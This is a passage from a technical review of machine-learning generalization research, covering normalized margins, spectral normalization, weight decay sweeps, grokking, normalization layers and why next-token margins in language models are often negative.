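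They trained five-layer networks of width 2,048 to tell even from odd digits, with target margins from 0.001 to 10, and averaged the outputs of many networks with the same target. Test accuracy rose with both the number of networks averaged and the margin. A single network with a large margin was as accurate as the average of many networks with small margins. The curves closely resembled those from the Gaussian process.

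This work built on *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021). That paper proved that, under mild conditions, a classifier that uses the average prediction makes at most $e\approx2.7$ times as many errors as a randomly drawn function makes on average. This guarantee is pessimistic, since averaging usually helps. For infinitely wide networks with large margins, the paper also derived PAC-Bayes bounds significantly tighter than a comparable Rademacher complexity bound.

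The model does not explain the twins that had the same margins, one from random sampling and the other from gradient descent. It describes random functions that fit the data, so it does not predict which of those functions a training algorithm is more likely to find.

### Limiting the norms

Many methods change only one part of the normalized margin. For example, *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds a loss term that pushes each training margin above a threshold, and justifies it with the spectral bound. But the bound improves only if the spectral complexity does not grow along with the margins.

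Spectral normalization limits the denominator instead. In its original form, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, it divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, used a looser version for classifiers:

$$W\;\leftarrow\;\frac{W}{\max(1,\;\|W\|_\sigma/\beta)} .$$

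This changes a matrix only if its spectral norm exceeds $\beta$. They chose $\beta$ using 500 validation images, and used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization in their main experiments. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Network | Training accuracy, no limit | Test accuracy, no limit | Training accuracy, with limit | Test accuracy, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
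| AlexNet | 100 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
| Inception | 100 | 85 | 100 | 86 |
| ResNet | 100 | 80 | 100 | 83 |
| One hidden layer | 98 | 49 | 68 | 53 |
| Two hidden layers | 99 | 51 | 79 | 56 |
| AlexNet, adversarial training | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |

In the first row, the limit increased AlexNet's normalized margins and made the margin-based bound about 100 times smaller, but test accuracy stayed at 79%. With the limit, even the raw margins separated true from random labels, which they had not done in 2017. Normalized margins can therefore increase greatly without improving test accuracy.

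In the two fully connected networks, test accuracy rose by 4 or 5 points, but training accuracy fell by 20 points or more. With over 20% of the training examples misclassified, the 10th-percentile margin is negative, so an increase in the low normalized margins cannot explain the improvement. The ResNet result fits the theory better, because test accuracy rose by 3 points while the network still fitted all its training data.

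The gains were larger in adversarial training, which trains and tests networks on images altered to cause errors. Limiting the spectral norms helps directly here because it restricts how much a small change in the image can change the output. The limit also worked better when it was enforced accurately. When Farnia and colleagues applied the limit of 1.6 to the convolution kernels instead of the full layers, the layers' actual spectral norms were above 7, and validation accuracy under attack was 55% instead of 60%.

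Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, also limited the stable rank, $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_\sigma^2$, which appears in the bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. Their method divides the matrix by its spectral norm, then shrinks all directions except the strongest by a common factor until the stable rank is at most a chosen value. For the $3\times3$ identity matrix, whose stable rank is 3, a target of 2 leaves one diagonal entry at 1 and lowers the other two to $1/\sqrt2$.

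On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet reached 72.4% test accuracy with ordinary training, 71.5% with spectral normalization, and about 73% with both spectral normalization and the limit on stable rank. Both methods greatly improved the margin-based complexity measures that Sanyal and colleagues computed, even though spectral normalization alone slightly lowered accuracy. A wide ResNet showed the same pattern. Adding the limit on stable rank raised accuracy above that of ordinary training in all five architectures they tested, and made the networks worse at fitting random labels. Some of its benefit may come from the lower rank of the weight matrices rather than from the margins.

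More recent experiments also found that large changes in the denominator need not affect accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45% accuracy. The product of the layers' rescaled spectral norms was 7,619 in the first network and 15.2 in the second. The second network's margins would have to be 500 times smaller for the normalized margins to be equal. The second network kept more of its accuracy on test images altered to cause errors, so the lower product helped on those images but not on ordinary ones.

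### Copying the weight norm

Experiments on grokking, the late jump in test accuracy, offer another way to intervene. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the total weight norm causally determines how long the jump is delayed. It also cites Golechha, who observed grokking without weight decay while the norm was rising and concluded that the norm is only a correlate.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests whether the weight norm alone explains when a network generalizes. It adds a loss term that pushes the network's representations toward the true structure of the task. In the fastest run, the network generalized 2.75 times as fast as it did without the term, even though the term raised the total weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. The experimenters then repeated 15 runs without the term but forced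 the weight norm to follow the same path, epoch by epoch, and none of the networks generalized.

At the same weight norm, the 15 networks memorized their training data with scores around 10,000, while the networks with the extra term stayed at a confidence of about 60% to 70%. The networks that failed therefore probably had larger margins relative to their total weight norm.

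## Experiment: changing weight decay and watching margins and accuracy

Weight decay is an intervention that people use in practice, unlike setting the margins directly. An experimenter can vary only the decay, keeping the data, network and optimizer fixed, and see whether normalized margins and test accuracy change together. Huang and Li ran such a sweep in November 2025 on networks that add numbers.

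### The task and the sweep

The task is to add $m$ whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and output the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. For $p=97$, the numbers 50, 60 and 7 add up to 117, so the answer is 20. The network's input is a vector $x$ of how often each of the $p$ possible numbers occurs. Its output is $V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ or $V\sin(Wx)$, with one score for each possible remainder.

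Huang and Li used wide, overparameterized networks. They trained them with Muon at a constant learning rate of 0.001, in batches of 1,024, for up to 300,000 epochs, and varied the strength of the decoupled decay. They ran each setting from three random starts and averaged the results. At the end of training they recorded the accuracy on the training data and on 10,000 new examples, the 0.5th percentile of the training margins, and the layer norms. Their normalized margins are

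$$\text{ReLU: }\frac{\gamma_{0.5\%}}{\|V\|_\sigma\,\|W\|_F},\qquad \text{sine: }\frac{\gamma_{0.5\%}}{\|V\|_{1,\infty}} .$$

They chose Muon for these denominators because, with decoupled weight decay, it limits each layer's spectral norm. This also limits the other two norms, up to factors that depend on the layer's size.

### Why the sine network's first layer drops out

The denominator for the sine network leaves out $W$ because the inputs are whole numbers. Adding $2\pi$ to an entry of $W$ changes the argument of the sine by a whole multiple of $2\pi$, so the output stays the same. Every sine network therefore has an equivalent whose first-layer weights all lie between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and the bound needs no limit on their size. This would not hold for fractional inputs such as a pixel brightness of 0.5, where adding $2\pi$ to the weight shifts the argument by $\pi$ and flips the sign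 of the sine.

Huang and Li applied weight decay only to $V$ in the sine networks, but to both layers in the ReLU networks. This makes sense because only $V$ sets the scale of a sine network's scores.

### What the two bounds promise

For the sine network, the bound on the error rate is

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\hat E_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|V\|_{1,\infty}}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{p}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

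For ReLU, the middle term becomes

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|V\|_\sigma\|W\|_F}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{pm}{n}}\right).$$

Neither bound depends on the width. In the sine bound, one factor of $\sqrt p$ comes from the $p$ weights that enter each hidden unit, and the other comes from the $p$ output classes.

For $p=97$ and a sine-normalized margin of 1, the sine bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds $97^2$, or about 9,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding two numbers gives $97^2$ ordered pairs, so the bound becomes informative only once there are as many training examples as entries in the addition table. Adding three numbers gives 912,673 ordered triples, so a training set can exceed 9,400 examples and still cover only a small part of the table. But the proof's constants include a factor of 24 and the square root of a logarithm, and these alone raise 9,400 to about 150 million.

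The ReLU bound looks better if we ignore the normalized margin, because $\sqrt{pm/n}$ falls below 1 at only 291 examples for $m=3$. But Huang and Li could prove that a ReLU network fits the task only by constructing one, and the normalized margin their construction guarantees shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. For three numbers modulo 97, the theorem requires about 30 million hidden units and, again ignoring constants, about $9\times10^{15}$ examples. They attribute this to their construction rather than to ReLU itself, since the ReLU networks they trained reached much larger margins at smaller widths.

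### What happened as decay increased

As decay increased through a moderate range, normalized margins and test accuracy rose together. With too much decay, training accuracy fell and generalization got worse. Huang and Li saw this pattern with both activation functions, and again when they changed the task to two numbers modulo 307 or four numbers modulo 53.

Some of this agreement follows from the design. Muon with decoupled decay caps the spectral norms, so stronger decay should lower the denominators whatever the network learns. The margins shrank less than the denominators, which is informative because the design doesn't guarantee it. At the other end of the sweep, the 0.5th-percentile margin turns negative once the network misclassifies more than 0.5% of its training examples. The normalized margin is then negative too, so a large enough fall in training accuracy lowers it by definition.

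Huang and Li did not measure a path norm, so some of the rise in the normalized margin of their ReLU networks could come from decay rescaling the hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged. The sine networks give cleaner evidence because $\sin(cz)$ is not $c\sin z$, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the function. Decay could still raise the sine-normalized margin without changing the function, by removing duplicate units whose outgoing weights cancel.

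The sweep also doesn't show what causes a change in accuracy. Decay changes the normalized margin, the rank of the weight matrices and how fast the initial weights fade, and any of these could improve accuracy. Isolating the effect of the margin would require comparing networks with the same decay and different normalized margins, or with the same normalized margin and different decay. Among the image networks that Jiang and colleagues studied, the Frobenius-normalized margin added almost nothing to the ranking once the decay setting was known.

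How much weight decay is too much depends on the architecture. In a separate experiment, Huang and Li trained sine networks on sums of 2 to 19 numbers with seven decay strengths from 0 to 0.3, then tested them on sums of up to 811 numbers. Adding a bias to the first layer kept accuracy high over a wider range of decay strengths.

### Why AlexNet's margins did not move

In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay, applied as a squared-norm penalty. The distribution of normalized margins did not visibly shift toward larger values. They also reported that weight decay had no significant effect on generalization, in line with earlier evidence that regularization improves test error only slightly.

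Their result therefore does not contradict a link between normalized margins and accuracy, because neither of them moved much. It does contradict the idea that weight decay reliably raises normalized margins. Bartlett and colleagues left the design of a regularizer that does so as an open problem. At least four differences could explain why Huang and Li's networks behaved differently:

- **Task.** Modular addition follows an exact rule, so a network that memorizes the training examples can be near chance on new ones, while a network that learns the rule is perfect. Decay can tip training from one solution to the other. AlexNet already generalizes fairly well without decay, which leaves less to gain.
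- **Denominator.** Bartlett and colleagues divided by spectral complexity, whereas Huang and Li's ReLU denominator includes a Frobenius norm. When only decay changed in the 2019 study of Jiang and colleagues, the Frobenius-normalized margin tracked generalization well and the spectral one hardly at all.
- **Optimizer.** Bartlett and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no built-in limit on the size of an update, so decay does not set a definite limit on the weights as it does with Muon.
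- **Strength of decay and length of training.** Decay takes about $1/(\alpha\lambda')$ steps to act, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda'$ the decay setting. In Huang and Li's sweep, a setting of 0.1 would need 10,000 steps, and a full run has at least 300,000. At AlexNet's learning rate of 0.01, a common penalty of 0.0005 would need 200,000 steps, or about 500 epochs with batches of 128.

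The norm in the denominator and the length of training are the easiest differences to check. One could train AlexNet for longer under the same penalties and compute both the Frobenius and spectral normalized margins. If only the Frobenius version rose, the choice of norm would explain much of the disagreement. The difference between tasks is harder to remove, and it limits how far the result on modular addition applies to photographs.

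### Grokking and the largest normalized margin

Grokking, the late jump in test accuracy after a network has memorized its training data, is another test of the link between margins and accuracy. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), weight decay was essential in those tasks. Later in 2022, *Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, reported grokking on other kinds of tasks. The architecture, data and training accuracy stay the same during the delay, so they can't explain the jump.

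The normalized margin could explain grokking. Musat describes a theoretical account in which training keeps reducing the weight norm after memorization while still fitting the data. With the square loss, an exact fit fixes every training margin, so reducing the weight norm raises the normalized margin even though training loss and accuracy don't change.

For modular addition we can also see what kind of solution a larger normalized margin favors. Write $y$ for the correct remainder and $q$ for any candidate. A sine network with two hidden units can produce the scores

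$$s_q=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{p}(y-q)\Big),$$

which are highest at $q=y$. Huang and Li give this construction for sums of any fixed length. The score of the correct class is 1, but for $p=97$ its neighbors score 0.998, so the margin is tiny. A second pair of hidden units can add a cosine with another frequency, which separates the neighbors better. With $2p$ hidden units, enough for a sine and a cosine at every frequency, the wrong scores cancel. The table shows the results for $p=97$.

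| Frequencies used | Hidden units | Margin | Largest row $\ell_1$ norm of $V$ | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0021 | 1.41 | 0.0015 | 100% |
| 1 and 10 | 4 | 0.205 | At most 2.83 | At least 0.072 | 100% |
| All | 194 | 97 | At most 194 | At least 0.5 | 100% |

Adding one frequency raises the normalized margin about fiftyfold, which would help explain why training that favors large normalized margins produces periodic features with several frequencies. Huang and Li credit this explanation to Morwani and colleagues (2024), among others.

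For this to explain grokking, networks that only memorize must have smaller normalized margins than those that learn the rule. Huang and Li's sine theorem guarantees this once $n$ is large enough for the bound to be informative, because every network with a normalized margin of at least 0.5 must then generalize. But the theorem does not cover the small data sets on which researchers usually study grokking. The table also shows that a network with a much smaller normalized margin can generalize just as well, since normalized margins that differ by a factor of more than 300 occur with the same perfect accuracy.

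Huang and Li report that Mohamadi and colleagues (2024), studying sums of two numbers, found that the network first behaves like a fixed kernel and then learns new features. This matches the contrast Wei and colleagues drew between kernel predictors and networks trained with a small penalty.

### Margins measured during grokking

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked margins as a network went from memorizing to generalizing. They trained a two-layer network with 128 hidden units and squared activations to add two numbers modulo 97, using the square loss and AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01. By step 8,000, the network had memorized about 98% of the training examples, but test accuracy was still below 5%. Test accuracy reached 95% at about step 12,600.

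The median margin on test inputs was 0.025 at step 11,000, 0.105 at step 12,500, 0.470 at step 20,000 and 0.611 at step 100,000, so most of the growth came after the jump in accuracy. These are raw margins, but the weight norms allow a rough correction. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the first layer's Frobenius norm grew from 726 to 1,040. The output depends on the square of that layer's weights, so this growth alone could double the scores. The median margin rose by only 30%, so it fell by more than a third relative to the size of the weights, while test accuracy did not drop. The normalized margin may have helped cause the jump in accuracy, but it did not track accuracy afterward.

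Weight decay made little difference to when this network grokked. The transition came at about step 12,700 without decay and about step 13,400 with a decay of 0.1. This conflicts with the early finding that decay is essential, and with *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), which reports no grokking without decay. The choice of loss function may explain some of the difference. When Mehendale and Chopra switched to cross-entropy at the same learning rate, only one of five networks grokked within 100,000 steps. So decay can bring on late generalization but isn't always necessary for it.

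### Too little decay and too much

Several sweeps from 2026 locate the useful range of weight decay on modular arithmetic. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, networks trained on two tasks took about 98,000 steps to grok at a decay of 0.1, and between 28,000 and 45,000 at 0.2 to 0.3. Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer with cross-entropy for 25,000 steps. At a decay of 1.0, 29 of 30 runs grokked, but all six runs at 0.1 and 0.3 memorized the training data and never generalized. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) puts the threshold far lower, at 0.0158, based on 210 runs, and also reports collapse when decay is too strong.

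These thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because they depend on how long training lasts. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay proportional to $1/(\alpha\lambda')$ when decay is weak, so training with ten times weaker decay has to last about ten times as long. A run that stops too early looks as though its decay were below a threshold, so longer training should lower the threshold. The two-task results roughly fit this rule, since doubling or tripling the decay cut the delay by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

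Pracher and colleagues also explain why there is an upper limit that longer training cannot remove. Their theory covers homogeneous networks with the square loss and the penalty form of decay. It follows a quantity $\Lambda$, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights can move the output along one periodic component of the correct answer. For a two-layer network, the share of that component that the output reproduces on the training data is

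$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay in suitable units. Decay thus always leaves some error, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The remaining error pushes $\Lambda$ up and decay pulls it down, until they balance at

$$\Lambda_*=\sqrt{\lambda^2+c}-\lambda .$$

The constant $c$ combines the size of the component in the correct answer with the strength of the push. Suppose $c=1$ and the network generalizes only if $\Lambda$ reaches the threshold $\Lambda_*=0.5$. At $\lambda=0.1$, $\Lambda$ settles at 0.90 and the network reproduces 82% of the component. At $\lambda=1$, $\Lambda$ settles at 0.41, below the threshold, and the network reproduces only 17%. The highest decay that still meets the threshold is $\lambda=0.75$. Above that, longer training does not help. At still higher decay, the network cannot fit its training data either.

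To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. The regions where networks generalized or failed had the predicted shape, and the delay scaled as predicted. A smaller grid of transformers gave similar results, although the theory does not strictly apply to them. The scaling of the delay alone cannot confirm the whole mechanism, because delays scale the same way in some linear models with fixed features.

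This theory uses margins only on new examples. As $\Lambda$ grows, the test margins rise smoothly, and each prediction becomes correct when its margin crosses zero. If many margins cross zero at about the same time, test accuracy jumps. The theory does not divide by a weight norm, so it explains both the benefit and the harm of weight decay without using the normalized training margin.

### Decay and low rank

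Weight decay may also improve accuracy by lowering the rank of the weight matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes weight decay sweeps, first published in 2024, on an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. Decay ranged from 0 to 0.1 for the image classifier and from 0 to 10 for the others. The sweeps measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions of a weight matrix that matter. A matrix with $k$ equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of $k$, and the number falls as a few directions come to dominate.

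In all four networks, stronger decay lowered the effective rank, and too much decay made the weight norms collapse. Moderate decay could improve performance over no decay. Yunis found that, very roughly, lower rank went with better generalization and a smaller gap between training and validation error, until performance collapsed. Low rank is therefore related to decay and accuracy in much the same way as Huang and Li's normalized margins, so we can't determine which one matters from a sweep that measures only one of them.

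Mehendale and Chopra's 2026 experiments are evidence against low rank as the cause, at least in grokking. In their transformer, the effective rank of one weight matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that happened at step 6,500 or step 21,000. Limiting the rank of that matrix from the start never made the network generalize sooner on average. Limiting the rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector, stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

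They also found that stronger decay does not always lower rank. In the two-layer network, effective rank fell by 14.9% late in training without decay, but by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1. Without decay, rank fell because a few leading directions kept growing while the others stayed the same size. Decay limited that growth.

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) suggests the opposite. It replaces ordinary weight decay with a version that penalizes the sum of the singular values, which favors low rank directly. On modular addition, models trained with ordinary decay reached high test accuracy only when the decay was strong and the training set was large. The low-rank version also worked with 40% to 60% of the data and with weaker decay. It cut the effective rank of the attention matrices from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps, while the rank stayed at about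 25 under ordinary decay.

The two papers restrict rank in different ways. Mehendale and Chopra imposed fixed limits, mainly on the embedding and on one layer outside the attention block, whereas the second paper used a penalty, so the number of directions kept depends on training. Low rank may help in attention matrices but hurt in the embedding. The networks in the second paper are also scale-invariant, so ordinary weight decay cannot change their predictions just by shrinking the weights.

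## Networks with normalization layers, and language models

Most networks in use today contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The size of the weights just before such a layer often has no effect on the network's predictions, so a normalized margin that divides by that size is arbitrary. Normalized margins are also difficult to use with language models, which usually can't fit their training data and have many margins that stay negative.

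### Weights whose size has no effect

Batch normalization takes the signal entering a unit, subtracts its average over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. LayerNorm does the same across all the units in a layer, separately for each example. RMSNorm, which is common in language models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the layer's signals.

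Suppose a unit has incoming weights $w$, and batch normalization acts on its signal $w\cdot x$, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the batch. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the signal, its mean and its standard deviation by $c$, so the result is the same as before:

$$\frac{c\,w\cdot x-c\,\mu}{c\,\sigma}=\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The equality is not quite exact, because software adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that LayerNorm has the same property only if we scale the layer's whole weight matrix by one factor.

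Dividing margins by a product of layer norms doesn't give a meaningful measure in networks with normalization layers. If a network has 20 layers, each followed by a normalization layer, and we divide all their weights by 10, every prediction and margin stays the same, but the product falls by a factor of $10^{20}$ and the normalized margin rises by the same factor.

Normalization also undermines the theory of how weight decay raises the margin. In a homogeneous network, larger margins require larger weights, so the penalty forces training to achieve a large margin relative to the size of the weights. But van Laarhoven shows that a penalty on the weights before a normalization layer doesn't constrain the network's function, because shrinking those weights lowers the penalty without changing the function. The trade-off between margin and penalty remains only for weights with no normalization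 after them, such as those of the output layer.

### Weight decay as a learning rate

Weight decay nevertheless improves test accuracy in many of these networks. Van Laarhoven's explanation is that it changes how fast the weights turn.

Write $\ell(w)$ for the training loss, where $w$ is a weight vector whose size has no effect, and $u=w/\|w\|_2$ for its direction. Moving $w$ straight outward does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. The gradient also shrinks as $w$ grows, because a longer vector must move further to turn by the same angle: $\nabla\ell(w)=\nabla\ell(u)/\|w\|_2$. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ therefore changes the direction by

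$$u_{t+1}\approx u_t-\frac{\alpha}{\|w_t\|_2^2}\,\nabla\ell(u_t).$$

The effective learning rate is $\alpha/\|w_t\|_2^2$. One factor of $\|w_t\|_2$ appears because the gradient is smaller when the weight vector is longer, and the other because the step is divided by the vector's length to give the relative change. With $\alpha=0.1$, the effective learning rate is 0.001 for a weight vector of length 10 and 0.004 for one of length 5.

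Without weight decay, the weight vector can only get longer, because each step is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step adds $\alpha^2G^2/\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared length, where $G$ is the length of $\nabla\ell(u)$. Grosse (2022) shows in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* that if $G$ stays constant, the effective learning rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

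Weight decay works against this growth. A penalty of strength $\lambda'$ removes about $2\alpha\lambda'\|w\|_2^2$ from the squared length at each step. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, prove that if $G$ changes only slowly, the length settles near the point where growth and decay balance:

$$2\alpha\lambda'\|w\|_2^2=\frac{\alpha^2G^2}{\|w\|_2^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|w\|_2=\left(\frac{\alpha G^2}{2\lambda'}\right)^{1/4}.$$

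At this equilibrium, each step turns the vector by $\alpha G/\|w\|_2^2=\sqrt{2\alpha\lambda'}$ radians, regardless of $G$. The numbers below are for $\alpha=0.1$ and $G=1$.

| Penalty strength $\lambda'$ | Length at equilibrium | Effective learning rate | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.16 | 0.010 | 0.57° |
| 0.005 | 1.78 | 0.032 | 1.8° |

Ten times as much weight decay makes the vector turn about three times as fast, and a higher learning rate also makes it turn faster. In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li (2020) calls the product $\alpha\lambda'$ the intrinsic learning rate and conjectures that the number of steps to equilibrium is inversely proportional to it.

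Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the equilibrium for other optimizers by treating training as a random walk, and their predictions matched real networks well. With AdamW, the typical size of a single weight settles at $\sqrt{\alpha/(2\lambda')}$. For $\alpha=0.001$ and $\lambda'=0.1$ that is 0.07, far below the upper limit of about 10 that decoupled decay guarantees. The weights of all layers rotate at the same rate under AdamW, whereas under Adam with a penalty the rate depends on the size of each layer's gradients. Kosson and colleagues think this partly explains why AdamW works better.

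### Evidence from image networks

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effective learning rate explains why weight decay helps. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with batch normalization in every layer but the last. Weight decay raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Most of the gain came from applying it to the normalized layers, and applying it to the last layer made little difference.

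They then trained a network without weight decay, but after each epoch rescaled every normalized layer to the norm it had in the run with decay. The rescaling itself changes the effective learning rate but not the network's predictions, yet it closed almost the entire gap in accuracy between training with and without decay.

These results weigh against the idea that decay works through the normalized margin. Decay in the last layer could most directly raise the margin relative to the size of the weights, yet it made little difference. Zhang and colleagues did not measure margins, so they may have missed a change. But if they had divided the margins by the norms of all the layers, normalized margins could easily have risen along with accuracy under decay, simply because decay shrinks weights whose size doesn't affect the network's output.

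Later work extended the argument beyond exactly scale-invariant networks. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay and three different learning rates, then lowered all three rates to the same small value halfway through. The networks finished with the same training loss and total weight norm, but different test errors. Their average margins relative to the total norm were probably similar, so those margins can't easily explain the difference in test error.

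D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit of weight decay to noise. Decay combined with a high learning rate keeps the training loss from falling to zero, so the gradients of different batches continue to differ. They conjecture that this noise leads training to networks whose outputs change less when the weights change. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, settings with the same product $\alpha\lambda'$ of learning rate and decay coefficient had similar test errors. Test error was lowest for a product in the middle of the range, so too much decay again increased it.

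### When in training decay matters

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found that weight decay matters more early in training than at the end. If it worked by selecting a final solution with small weights, it should matter most at the end. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched decay on or off partway through. Stopping decay after about 100 epochs did not reduce test accuracy. Starting it only at epoch 50 raised test error from 5% to 7%, even though it then stayed on for the remaining 150 epochs. Using decay only for the first 50 epochs worked almost as well as using it throughout.

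The final weight norm did not track accuracy. Networks with weight decay only in the first 50 epochs generalized better than networks whose 50 epochs of decay started at epoch 25, even though they ended with larger norms. Normalized margins computed at the end of training would rank these networks in the wrong order, unless the first group's raw margins were large enough to offset its larger norms.

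Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, traced the effect of weight decay's timing to the effective learning rate. Weight norms grow mostly at the start of training, so early decay keeps them small for the rest of the run, while late decay takes many epochs to shrink them. When they trained networks without decay but rescaled the weights after each epoch to match the norms from runs with early or late decay, they roughly reproduced those runs' results.

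The learning-rate schedule may add to the effect. Golatkar and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.97 after each epoch. Weight decay acts at a rate of $\alpha\lambda'$, so by epoch 100 it acted about 20 times more slowly than at the start. However, they saw a similar pattern with a schedule that lowers the learning rate in a few large steps. They also saw it without batch normalization, so the pattern does not require exact scale invariance.

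Bjorck and colleagues also found that the weight norm grew during training with true labels but stayed almost constant with shuffled ones. If raw margins are similar in both cases, dividing by the weight norm would give these newer networks larger normalized margins on shuffled labels, wrongly suggesting better generalization. In AlexNet, by contrast, random labels went with smaller normalized margins. Bjorck and colleagues found a related problem with measures of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change. Measures that depend on the scale of the weights often ranked the networks wrongly, while one that changed each weight in proportion to its size ranked them correctly.

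### Language models trained on fresh text

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). It scores every possible next token given the preceding text. Developers often train these models on so much text that they use most of it only once. The training loss then mostly measures performance on text the model has not yet trained on, so there is almost no generalization gap for a normalized margin to predict.

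D'Angelo and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, usually 256 tokens long, for a total of about 3.3 billion tokens. The gap was close to zero even without decay, but decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final *training* loss. An earlier study they cite had found an improvement of about 0.02 in larger models.

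Their explanation is again the effective learning rate. In many language models, normalization comes at the start of a block of layers instead of right after each matrix, so scaling one matrix does change the function. But smaller weights still change direction faster. Adam's steps have nearly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is $\alpha/\|w\|_2$ instead of $\alpha/\|w\|_2^2$. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout training.

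The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. The adjusted runs diverged with bfloat16, a number format that uses less memory because it stores 7 bits of a number's fraction instead of 23. In a separate test with longer sequences and a learning rate of 0.001, training in bfloat16 without weight decay diverged for all three random starts. Weight decay prevented the divergence. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented it, but made training slower.

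Later results on fresh text are mixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay did not help models with a billion parameters in one pass over 96 billion tokens, and that they learned faster without it. This may conflict less with the GPT-2 results than it seems to, because decay also slowed progress at first in those runs and helped only near the end, when the learning rate had fallen.

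The best weight decay setting also depends on how long the model is trained. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested a range of settings on models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, validation loss (the loss on held-out text) was lowest at settings between 0.5 and 1.0, well above the usual default of 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1.0. A setting of 10 made the loss much worse.

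*Power Lines* (2025) describes a way to understand this dependence. Under AdamW, the weights are a moving average of past updates over about the last $1/(\alpha\lambda')$ steps, which is also how long decay takes to act. If a longer run needs to average over more steps, its decay should be weaker, as Han and colleagues found.

Validation loss may not be the right target, however. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, training them further on specific tasks. Results on reasoning tasks were best when the earlier training used a weight decay of 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 at 140. Some models with a worse validation loss did better on the task after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that weight decay keeps a model easier to change, a benefit that neither the generalization gap nor the margin on the original text would capture.

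### Why many next-token margins are negative

Even a perfect language model would have many negative margins, because the preceding text rarely determines the next token. Suppose the same text appears twice in the training data, followed once by token $a$ and once by token $b$. If the model gives these tokens scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, the margin is at most $s_a-s_b$ in the first case and at most $s_b-s_a$ in the second. These bounds sum to zero, so at least one of the margins is zero or negative.

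Now suppose that three tokens can follow a text, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The lowest expected cross-entropy comes from scores equal to the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a constant. The margins are then

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}=0.51,\qquad \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}=-0.51,\qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=-0.92 .$$

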